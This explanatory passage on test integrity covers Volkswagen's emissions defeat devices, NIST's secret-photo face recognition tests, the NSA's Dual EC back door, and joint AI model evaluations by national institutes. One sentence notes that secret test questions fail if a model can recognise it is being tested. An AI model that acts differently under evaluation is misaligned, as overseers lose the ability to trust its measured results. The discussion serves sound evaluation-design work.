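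The researchers rented two of the cars and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer could choose or prepare them. They are Vehicles A, B and C in the report. Scientific American identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW that both used urea.

The instrument travelled in the car, sampled the exhaust and measured its flow. With gas bottles, a driver and a passenger, it added about 300 kilograms to each Volkswagen. The team checked it against gases of known concentration before and after every route. They also ran the Passat on rollers at the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, and measured the exhaust with both the portable instrument and the laboratory's equipment. On the American test cycle, the portable instrument measured 0.015 grams of NOx per kilometre and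 the laboratory's equipment measured 0.018. On the European cycle, they measured 0.035 and 0.037.

On the road, the team drove five set routes. The limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre, and these were the average results:

| Test | Jetta (g/km) | Passat (g/km) | BMW (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official American cycle, on rollers | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
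| City streets, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City streets, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| City streets, San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Thompson and colleagues summarised the Jetta's emissions as 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat's as 5 to 20 times. The BMW's emissions were around the limit except on the mountain road, where they were about ten times the limit. An instrument error of 20% could not explain differences this large.

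The Los Angeles city route followed nearly the same streets as the drive on which the official test cycle was based. There the Jetta emitted 45 times as much NOx as it had on the laboratory rollers, and the Passat about 50 times. The road tests should have produced lower figures, because they started with warm engines and the official cycle includes a cold start.

Hard driving does not explain the gap either. In the American high-speed cycle on rollers, the Passat's emissions were 97% below the limit, excluding a run when its soot filter was cleaning itself. On the Los Angeles highway, they were eight times the limit. Both drives averaged 78 km/h, but the laboratory cycle demanded about 1.8 times as much power per kilogram of car as the highway did.

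The BMW showed that a diesel could come close to the limit in real traffic. Its run through Los Angeles fell on a public holiday with light traffic, which probably helped, but it also did well in San Francisco, where the Passat emitted 15 times as much.

The researchers suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small or that the car might be conserving urea, but they did not accuse anyone of cheating. They took the good laboratory results as confirmation that both Volkswagens were working as intended. They also warned against generalising from three cars. The BMW's result on the mountain road supports their caution, since high emissions on one route do not prove that a car has a defeat device.

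ICCT (2014), published in October, combined these results with European data, for a total of 15 cars and 97 trips. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the group advising the Commission on road tests. Some of the Commission's advisers therefore had evidence of the problem almost a year before the scandal.

### From a discrepancy to an admission

The university could measure the gap but could not make Volkswagen explain it. A later presentation by West Virginia University (2019) credits CARB with continuing the work. CARB and the EPA opened their own investigations and refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the gap. In September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed defeat devices.

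The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. It covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen then said that 11 million of its diesel vehicles worldwide had the software.

A week later, the EPA told all manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), that it might add tests to the standard cycles, using any conditions that a car could reasonably meet in normal use. It did not describe the new tests, warning only that they might take longer and put more miles on the cars. It also reminded manufacturers that they had to supply production vehicles on request. Existing regulations already gave the EPA these powers, so it could have run such tests before the scandal.

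CARB announced tougher tests the same day. Less than six weeks later, on 2 November, the tests led it to send Volkswagen a letter headed *Defeat Device Screening* (CARB, 2015) about larger Audi, Porsche and Volkswagen models with 3.0-litre engines. These emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the company then admitted that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since the 2009 model year had a defeat device, which brought the American total to about 590,000 cars. The regulators would probably have needed longer to find a cheat at another company, because they already suspected Volkswagen. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil penalties and customs claims.

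### Who paid for the European test

Europe's test was as predictable as the American one, and the people who carried it out depended on the carmakers. A new model needed approval from a national authority, which relied on testing companies, called technical services, that the carmakers chose and paid. Most tests took place in the carmakers' laboratories, and carmakers could rehearse as often as they liked before inviting the technical service to the final test. The European Parliament's inquiry found that fees were a significant source of income for both the authorities and the technical services, and that both made only the checks the law required.

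Carmakers could also choose which authority approved their cars. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, pointed out that any of 28 national authorities could approve a car for sale throughout the European Union. An authority that asked difficult questions risked losing the work to another country. Paul Ehrlich's laboratory had also depended on fees from the companies it tested, but German law gave serum makers no alternative laboratory.

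The campaign group called this regulatory capture. The fees gave authorities a reason to be lenient, but they do not prove that anyone approved a car in return for business. According to Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil*, the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities told the inquiry that they had made no checks outside the approval test. After the scandal, several countries retested diesels on the road and found that almost all recent models exceeded the NOx limits, some by more than ten times. The authorities could evidently have found the problem earlier with such tests.

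American carmakers have even more control over the first test, because they run it themselves without an outside witness. But the EPA repeats about 15% of the tests, choosing some at random and others because it suspects a risk. It also checks cars already on the market and can impose heavy penalties. These checks deter companies from inventing results, although the EPA missed Volkswagen's software while the agency used only the standard test cycles. By early 2019, no EU country had fined a carmaker for breaking the approval rules, though some had imposed fines under consumer or commercial law.

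### Europe's repairs

In 2011 the Commission had set up a group to improve NOx testing. In October 2012 the group chose to test cars on the road with portable instruments rather than in a laboratory with randomly generated driving cycles. The scandal sped up the legislation. Since September 2019, every new car model on sale has had to pass a road test of 90 to 120 minutes through city, country and motorway traffic. The car's average emissions must stay below the limit both for the whole trip and for the city part.

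The limit for diesels in the laboratory is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The road limit is higher, officially because portable instruments are less accurate. The Commission proposed 128 milligrams, but the final rules allowed 168 until the end of 2020 and 114.4 after that. The first road limit was more than double the laboratory limit. That gap was far larger than the difference between the two instruments in California, although that comparison involved only one car.

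New rules also require checks on cars already in use. National authorities must road-test some of the models they have approved, using three to ten cars of each. Separate market surveillance authorities must test one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, and at least a fifth of those tests must cover exhaust emissions. The Netherlands could meet this low minimum with three cars a year. The Joint Research Centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year, and the Commission developed guidance on surprise tests and modified road trips that could reveal defeat devices.

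Regulation 2018/858, which took full effect in September 2020, gave the Commission direct powers for the first time. It can review the work of national authorities, test cars, suspend or withdraw approvals and order recalls. It can also fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle, but only if no national authority has already fined them. The regulation also lets recognised independent groups run tests, but a portable measuring system costs about €80,000.

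Emissions from new cars fell considerably. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met the 168-milligram limit in the road test. Earlier diesels approved under the previous standard, Euro 5, had averaged about 800 milligrams on the road, and those approved under the first version of Euro 6 about 450. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new cars' figures come from the approval test, which manufacturers prepare for, and the older averages do not.

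Cars already on the road improved much less. Carmakers recalled more than 10 million in Europe, mostly for software updates, but few results are public. Automobile clubs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland tested nine updated cars on a motorway cycle and found that NOx had fallen by about 25%, to an average of 590 milligrams. In the United States, Volkswagen had to bring its cars below the limit or scrap them.

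Manufacturers can also design cars for the new test, because its limits are public. It excludes temperatures below −7°C, altitudes above 1,300 metres and trips with more than 1,200 metres of climbing per 100 kilometres. The California mountain route where the BMW did badly reached 1,320 metres and climbed at least 1,700 metres per 100 kilometres. A car could therefore pass the European test and still behave like the BMW on a mountain road. The European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might design cars for the test conditions, and suggested testing outside them.

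### Publishing the method but not the test

A fixed procedure lets buyers and regulators compare products, but also shows manufacturers what to optimise. A measurement body can keep much of the first benefit and reduce the second problem by separating the method, which it publishes, from the particular test, which it keeps secret until the product is final. For cars, this could work as follows:

1. The body publishes the pollutant and its limit, the range of permitted speeds, temperatures and hills, the requirements for instruments, and the rule for calculating the result.
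2. It buys or borrows cars from dealers and owners.
3. It draws a route and conditions at random from the published range.
4. After the test, it publishes the route, the conditions and the raw data, so that the manufacturer can repeat the measurement.

Drawing the test conditions by lot also protects the body from accusations of choosing a harsh test for a company it disliked. The Metre Convention's members distributed their kilograms by lot for a similar reason. A manufacturer might still suspect the body of repeating the draw until it got the result it wanted, so an outsider should witness the draw.

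The fixed cycle is still useful alongside the random test. Its results can be compared from year to year, and investigators can use a large gap between the two results to decide where to look. The Jetta's ratio of 45 on the Los Angeles streets was a much stronger warning than its road emissions alone would have been.

If a car pollutes heavily in a fraction q of the permitted test conditions, n independent random tests will all miss the problem with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.2, a single test misses it 80% of the time, while ten tests miss it about 11% of the time. The permitted range has to be wide, because no number of tests will find a problem that occurs only outside it.

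Random tests also make comparisons less fair. The BMW's average emissions were more than eight times higher on the mountain road than on the highway, so a cleaner car assigned a harder route could look worse than a dirtier one. A body that wants to rank products can give them all the same secret test, publish it afterwards and write a new one for the next round. AI evaluators use held-out data similarly, although secret questions are not enough if a model can recognise that it is being tested.

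## NIST's face recognition tests and its withdrawn random number standard

Carmakers knew every detail of the official emissions test, so Volkswagen could write software that recognised it. NIST makes such cheating harder in its tests of face recognition software by keeping the test photographs secret. Developers submit their programs voluntarily, and even the industry's trade association praises the tests.

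NIST was less careful with its 2006 standard for generating random numbers. The standard included a method from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also helps to protect American ones. The method probably gave the NSA a hidden way to break the encryption of anyone who used it.

### Compiled software and secret photographs

A face recognition program converts a photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with the list from another photograph. If their similarity reaches a set threshold, the program reports a match. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a miss fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses, so the rate of one error is hard to interpret without the rate of the other.

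Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), a developer sends NIST an encrypted, compiled library, which is software that computers can run but people cannot easily read. NIST treats the library as a business secret, uses it only for the agreed test and does not share it without permission. The developer can therefore keep its source code, training photographs and training methods to itself.

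In return, NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name and accepts no anonymous entries. A developer can withdraw without a trace only before NIST receives its software, so it must decide before seeing its score. The agreement developers sign lets them advertise their results if they add that NIST does not endorse the product. Jess Ritchie had signed no such agreement when he advertised his battery powder as government tested and approved.

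Companies have good reasons to take part. A good score can win customers because, as SecureIDNews reported in *NIST launches ongoing face recognition test to evaluate accuracy*, NIST intends the results to help government agencies and police forces choose products. Engineers also learn where their software falls short, according to an article by AFCEA, a professional association for military electronics. They could not easily find this out themselves, since NIST's photographs come from police, visa and border records. The Security Industry Association, in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, called the programme the world's most respected evaluator of face recognition algorithms.

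Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka run the tests at NIST. Their rules, which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, make it hard to tune a program to the test:

- NIST provides no training photographs, and the software may not adapt to the photographs it processes.
- NIST runs the software on its own computers, so the developer does not see the test photographs.
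- The software may not contact a server or any other outside resource. If NIST catches it trying, NIST stops all the organisation's tests, deletes its reports and may disclose the violation.
- A developer can usually submit only one program every four months.

The four-month limit matters because a developer can learn something from each published score. If a developer submitted 100 equally good versions of a program and their scores varied independently by chance, the best score would be, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the versions' true level. With three versions, the most the limit allows in a year, the best score would be only about 0.85 standard deviations above it.

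Buyers still cannot be sure they are getting the program NIST tested, because a developer may submit a prototype that it does not sell. NIST reports speed and memory use as well as accuracy, which would reveal a prototype too slow for real use, but would not reveal every way a prototype differs from the product.

### The 2019 demographic study

By 2019 many people suspected that face recognition worked less well for some groups than others. Much of the debate relied on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising who someone is. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested recognition itself in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots, portraits from immigration and visa applications, and pictures taken at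 border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so the researchers used country of birth for the others.

The largest differences were in false matches, which were often 10 to more than 100 times as common in one group as in another. Miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration portraits, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs matter, although the researchers did not investigate causes. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

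A false match can have worse consequences when police search a whole database, because it may lead to a false accusation. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, NIST found higher rates of false matches for African American women, as Price (2019) reported in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

However, a few developers, including the French company Idemia, had submitted search algorithms with no detectable difference in false matches. Grother and colleagues therefore published more than 1,200 pages of charts, mostly for individual algorithms, and refused to average across them. They compared doing so to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami.

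The Security Industry Association (2020) replied that the errors were rare, pointing out that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the mugshots. This is compatible with NIST's finding. If the rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, both are far below 1%, and either might be acceptable at a passport gate, which compares each traveller with one photograph. But a program that compared a suspect separately with each of 1.6 million mugshots would produce about 16 false matches at the lower rate and 1,600 at the higher one. Some search algorithms avoid this by keeping their false match rate steady as the database grows.

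Another objection was that NIST's posed portraits did not represent everyday conditions. Grother and colleagues answered that false matches differed between groups even in good photographs, that the border pictures were lower quality, and that many government systems use standard portraits. This is a good answer for passport checks but not for surveillance, because the study used no images from security cameras or the internet. US Customs and Border Protection defended its use of the technology and described the steps it takes to make it more reliable, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. These critics questioned how the results applied to real systems but did not dispute NIST's error counts.

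NIST's choice of what to publish also affects what developers improve. NIST had given developers figures on demographic differences since 2017, but Grother and colleagues acknowledged that the tests mainly encouraged them to reduce missed matches overall. They planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates for all groups.

### The same design for AI models

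In July 2026 NIST adapted this approach for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests AI models on unpublished data. NIST had used a similar design in an earlier competition, running entrants' software on a secret collection of trained AI models. In AITE, data providers supply a data set and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others.

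The first three tests all ask models to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their subjects and sizes:

| Subject | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events, such as emergencies | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines misses and false alarms |

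With 10,000 independent trials, a measured error rate of 10% would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard that gives each model's name, score and uncertainty. At launch, it had results for only one model, an open-source example, and the first evaluation period was scheduled for August. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests eventually.

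None of the first three tests measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. This claim is more modest than those people might draw from many AI benchmarks, and easier to defend.

Two differences from face recognition could cause problems. An outside data provider knows the answers, so NIST has to trust it not to share them or train its own model on them. Leading AI companies may also be more reluctant to hand over a model than face recognition companies are to submit a compiled library, because a thief could do much more with a stolen model. NIST promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not a state secret, but that may not be enough for the most valuable models.

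### A generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. Computers usually make them by collecting a small amount of physical randomness and stretching it into many numbers with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate its later output, including the keys.

NIST's 2006 standard offered four random number generators. The NSA's generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, according to Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen's *Dual EC* (2015). It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together to give other points on it. Adding s copies of P gives the point sP. A computer can do this quickly, but working backwards from sP to find s is practically impossible.

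Call the generator's secret state s₁. It produces an output, r₁, and a new state, s₂:

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

s₂ = x(s₁P)

Here x(…) means the point's horizontal coordinate. The generator removes 16 bits from r₁ and releases the rest.

Whoever chose the points could have made P a known multiple of Q, so that P = dQ for a secret number d. That person could then predict the generator's output:

1. They see a released number, such as one that a website sends openly when it sets up a secure connection. They try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values of the missing bits.
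2. For each candidate, they use the equation of the curve to find the point R = s₁Q.
3. They multiply by d, which gives dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
4. The horizontal coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state. Further output shows which candidate was correct.

Everyone else would have to work out d from P and Q, which is practically impossible. P and Q look the same whether or not anyone knows d, so testing the output would not show whether somebody did.

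Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment showing that the danger was practical. Their team replaced the points in several real encryption libraries with points for which they knew d. For one library from RSA Security, 16 processors recovered the generator's state from a secure web connection in under three seconds.

### How the NSA got its points into the standard

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, asked Don Johnson, a colleague outside NIST, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. A private key of this kind would open the back door. He added that the designers could have generated Q more openly, but that the NSA had rejected this and told him not to discuss it publicly.

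NIST and the NSA were also working on a parallel standard in X9, an industry committee whose members learned in 2005 that a back door was possible. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices needed them. NIST added instructions for generating other points but advised against it. It also required products to use the NSA's points to qualify for government validation, which many suppliers needed.

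In 2006 academic researchers found a separate flaw. The output was slightly biased, which should disqualify any random number generator. Discarding more bits of each output would have fixed the bias and made the back door impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST left the generator as it was.

NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time. In a draft passage about Dual EC's security, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood it. The best-qualified people available worked for the NSA. The law also required NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA, though not to obey them. A 1989 agreement between the two agencies went further and barred action on disputed security techniques until higher officials settled the dispute. The agreement was still in force in 2006, but there is no public evidence that the NSA invoked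 it over Dual EC.

American delegates had meanwhile persuaded the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt a text based on the X9 draft. Three standards bodies eventually endorsed Dual EC, but their agreement meant little because they had all worked from essentially the same text.

### From the 2007 warning to the 2013 disclosures

At a cryptography conference in August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed how whoever had chosen P and Q could predict the generator's output from a single number. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use Dual EC. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard. This was a weak defence, because a competently made back door would leave no such evidence.

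More than 50 validated software and hardware modules included Dual EC, and it was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE library, although most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would choose a generator so slow and suspicious. Validation was not much of a safeguard, since one library passed even though its version of Dual EC did not work.

On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in BSAFE. By early 2015 NIST was removing Dual EC from the standard (Kelsey, 2015, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST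 Crypto Process Review*).

In 2007, outsiders showed that the design required users to trust the NSA. NIST acted six years later, when the press reported the NSA's intentions, although the mathematics had not changed.

In 2014, Richard George, the NSA's former technical director for information security, said the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and did not mind if others chose different points. This innocent explanation is hard to reconcile with the validation rule, or with telling Johnson not to discuss a safer way to generate Q. Still, nobody has published the number d, so the case that the NSA kept it rests on the leaked documents and the agency's behaviour.

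### The outside review

In February 2014 NIST's director asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to arrange a review. The committee, which succeeded the one that had advised reinstating Allen Astin during the battery dispute, recruited seven outside experts. It published their individual assessments with its own conclusions in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

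The experts agreed that NIST's process had failed but disagreed about who was to blame. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately weakened the generator. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent and said he did not have enough information to tell whether it had also been complicit. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST's staff were probably too hard on themselves.

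Preneel's caution was reasonable, because the review took only a few months, the NSA sent nobody to the main meeting, and the NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the experts could see it. NIST was unusually candid. Its staff admitted they had asked whether there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to publish an algorithm that could have one.

The second question is easier to answer because it does not require judging the NSA's honesty. Felten suggested that NIST could have chosen new points at random in a public ceremony, which would have removed the need to trust either the NSA or NIST.

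The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. Kelsey describes several changes that followed:

- NIST must list NSA staff who help write a standard as co-authors, instead of thanking them in the acknowledgements.
- It requires public review and analysis of any algorithm from the NSA before considering it for a standard.
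- It publishes the comments it receives on draft standards and answers each one publicly.
- It planned to keep better records, because its staff had struggled to reconstruct how Dual EC got through.

NIST also put the review's papers online, along with emails, meeting notes and its agreement with the NSA. Kelsey doubted that the new procedures would be enough to prevent another Dual EC. He expected more from hiring independent experts and changing NIST's culture, including how it dealt with the NSA.

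### Open competitions

NIST already had a better way to choose encryption methods. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a cipher for the new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It published the 15 eligible designs and asked everyone to look for weaknesses. The entrants had the expertise to find flaws in their rivals' designs and a strong incentive to do so. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It ran a similar competition from 2007 to 2012 to choose SHA-3, an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint so that users can detect changes.

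The Data Encryption Standard, which AES replaced, shows why openness mattered. When NIST's predecessor adopted it in the 1970s, the NSA influenced two features of the design. The key was shortened, which weakened the cipher, and some internal tables were changed, which the designers did not explain. Academics later discovered a new method of attack and realised that the altered tables protected against it. The NSA had apparently strengthened the standard in one way and weakened it in another, and for years outsiders could not tell what effect each change had.

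People trust the result of a competition because many capable opponents, with the same information as NIST, have tried and failed to break the winner. They do not have to believe that NIST is honest or especially skilled, although it needs enough skill to choose well. In the face recognition tests, by contrast, outsiders have to believe that NIST keeps the photographs secret, runs every program fairly and counts correctly. Its record and detailed reports make this plausible, but nobody outside NIST can repeat the test on the same photographs.

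Competitions need many willing experts, and NIST cannot hold one for every document. Preneel observed that NIST had published more cryptographic standards and guidelines than researchers had time to examine. A public comment period offers little protection if few qualified people read the draft, and none if the agency ignores those who do, as NIST did when researchers pointed out Dual EC's bias.

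AI evaluators could improve their methods through competitions, for example by publishing a scoring program and rewarding anyone who finds a way to cheat it. They would have to keep the test questions secret, whereas publishing attacks on a cipher only helps designers make a stronger one.

### What a public body can safely keep secret

NIST's hidden photographs and the NSA's hidden number exposed users to very different risks. If NIST mishandled its photographs, a product might get a better ranking than it deserved. A buyer could discover this by testing the product on other photographs, and NIST could repair the test by collecting new ones. If the NSA knew d, it could read people's messages without their noticing, and no test of the generator would have revealed this. A measurement body can reasonably ask outsiders to trust it with secret test data if they have another way to check its results,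 but it should refuse a method whose safety depends on another agency's assurances.

Developers also had reason to give NIST access to their face recognition software, because they gained publicity and useful measurements and gave up little that a competitor could copy. An AI company may gain much less from a test for dangerous abilities, since a bad result could delay a profitable product. The success of the face recognition programme is therefore good evidence that voluntary tests can work for measuring ordinary performance, but weaker evidence that companies will volunteer for tests of dangerous abilities.

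Relying on a security agency is harder to avoid. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network may require classified knowledge, and security agencies have had a role in US model testing since June 2026. The NSA both protected and broke codes, and a security agency may similarly want to exploit the abilities it helps to measure. NIST's mistake was to depend on the NSA's experts without having its own who could challenge them. An AI institute that accepts a secret test from a security agency needs staff who can examine every question and rerun the scoring, and it should name the agency in its report.

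## Joint tests and draft standards for measuring language models

A language model is a set of numbers that anyone with permission can copy, so two laboratories can test exactly the same model, but they may still get different scores. In autumn 2024, three state institutes tested one model on the same school mathematics questions, and their first results differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network has since run larger joint tests and agreed on its first guidance, and NIST has drafted its own methods. The institutes now have better ways to make their scores agree, but researchers still dispute what the scores measure.

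### Three institutes and one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Meta had published the model's weights, so the institutes did not need its consent. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a pilot for finding methodological problems. The institutes knew that their benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

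GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step before answering. Singapore first measured 89.9%, well below the others. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. A model that reaches the limit may stop before answering. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

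SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model will invent an answer. The institutes deliberately used different prompts for this test. The score is F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gives.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1, %) | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
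|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The US institute spent extra time improving its SQuAD prompts and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British institute's. Both scores are correct, but the British one measures how the model performs with basic instructions, while the US one measures how it performs after an expert has worked on the prompt.

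The institutes printed Singapore's original score, so readers can see how much a small programming choice could matter. But they looked for a fault because one score stood out. If all three programs had misread the answers in the same way, the scores would have agreed and probably nobody would have checked. The report suggests that institutes register their methods before future tests, which would at least stop them from adjusting a method after seeing the others' results.

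The US institute also ran a third benchmark in 14 languages, but had no results from another institute to compare with its own. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Did the scores agree?

National metrology laboratories judge agreement by the normalised error, E_n, and investigate any value above 1. For the British and American scores, it gives:

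GSM8K: E_n = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 1.6 / 0.78 ≈ 2.05

SQuAD 2.0: E_n = (82.7 − 73.3) / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 9.4 / 0.5 = 18.8

Both pairs fail, but the calculation assumes that the figures after the ± sign are expanded uncertainties, which cover about 95% of the likely error. The report does not say what they are, but they are probably standard errors, which cover only about 68%. For GSM8K's usual test set of 1,319 questions, the formula √(p(1−p)/n) gives 0.5 points for the American score and 0.6 for the British one, matching the report's figures. Doubling the uncertainties halves E_n to about 1.02 for GSM8K, just above the limit, and 9.4 for SQuAD 2.0, still far above it.

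The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. Both institutes gave the same model the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. Luck in the choice of questions explains less of the gap than the formula allows, so the true E_n should be higher. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, for example, the GSM8K value would rise from 1.02 to 1.44. Calculating the actual correlation would require each institute's results for each question. The test cannot be applied to Singapore's scores because they have no stated uncertainty.

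The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight solved examples on GSM8K, and their scores differed by 0.2 points. The British score was lower, possibly because that team used different examples. E_n can show that two results are inconsistent, but not whether someone made a mistake or the laboratories measured different things. On SQuAD 2.0 the laboratories measured different things, as if one inspector had weighed a bag of shrimp with the ice and another had weighed it without.

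### Testing agents together

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps without help. Testing one involves more settings that laboratories may disagree about. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the Network's attempt to resolve these differences in 2025. Nine members took part, and the United States is not on the published list.

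Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The participants wrote or translated about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People then checked the judgements and disagreed with one judge about 23% of the time and with the other about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient. An institute that relied on such a judge could not correct this by adding more tasks, because the judge would tend to be too lenient on those as well.

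In the cybersecurity tests, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two other models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They began with a common set-up of ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Then each changed different settings:

- One model did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed.
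- Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.
- The models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A better model could have worked around the faults, but the scores may still have been too low.

UK AISI acknowledges that the exercise covered few models and had limited statistical power. Unlike NIST's face recognition tests, it did not name the models it tested. Withholding the names is reasonable in a trial of methods and probably made failures easier to discuss, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the measurements on the same models.

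A later joint test did name the model. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (CAISI was the American centre's name at the time). The two institutes gave 95% intervals for their main scores and stated their limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which by itself is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes published one shared set of results, so readers cannot tell how much their results would have differed if each had tested the model alone.

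### What the Network has agreed

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe the method well enough for others to repeat it, estimate the uncertainty and check transcripts for problems. Evaluators should also report each evaluation separately, in terms policymakers can follow. Few scientists would object to these points, but the members left harder questions open, including how much to publish about dangerous abilities and how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it.

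NIST called the consensus preliminary and said it reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including a draft standard published two weeks earlier. The agreement between the Network and NIST is therefore weak evidence that either is right, just as endorsements from three standards bodies were weak evidence that the NSA's random number generator was secure.

The Network's first detailed guidance came out in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not develop. Following it is voluntary. Its most useful advice concerns tuning. An evaluator who tries many prompts on a set of questions and reports the best score will overstate the model's ability, because some prompts do well by luck. The guidance therefore recommends three separate sets of questions:

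1. Two to five questions for trying things out by hand.
2. Typically 70% to 80% of the questions for choosing prompts and settings.
3. The remaining 20% to 30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished tuning.

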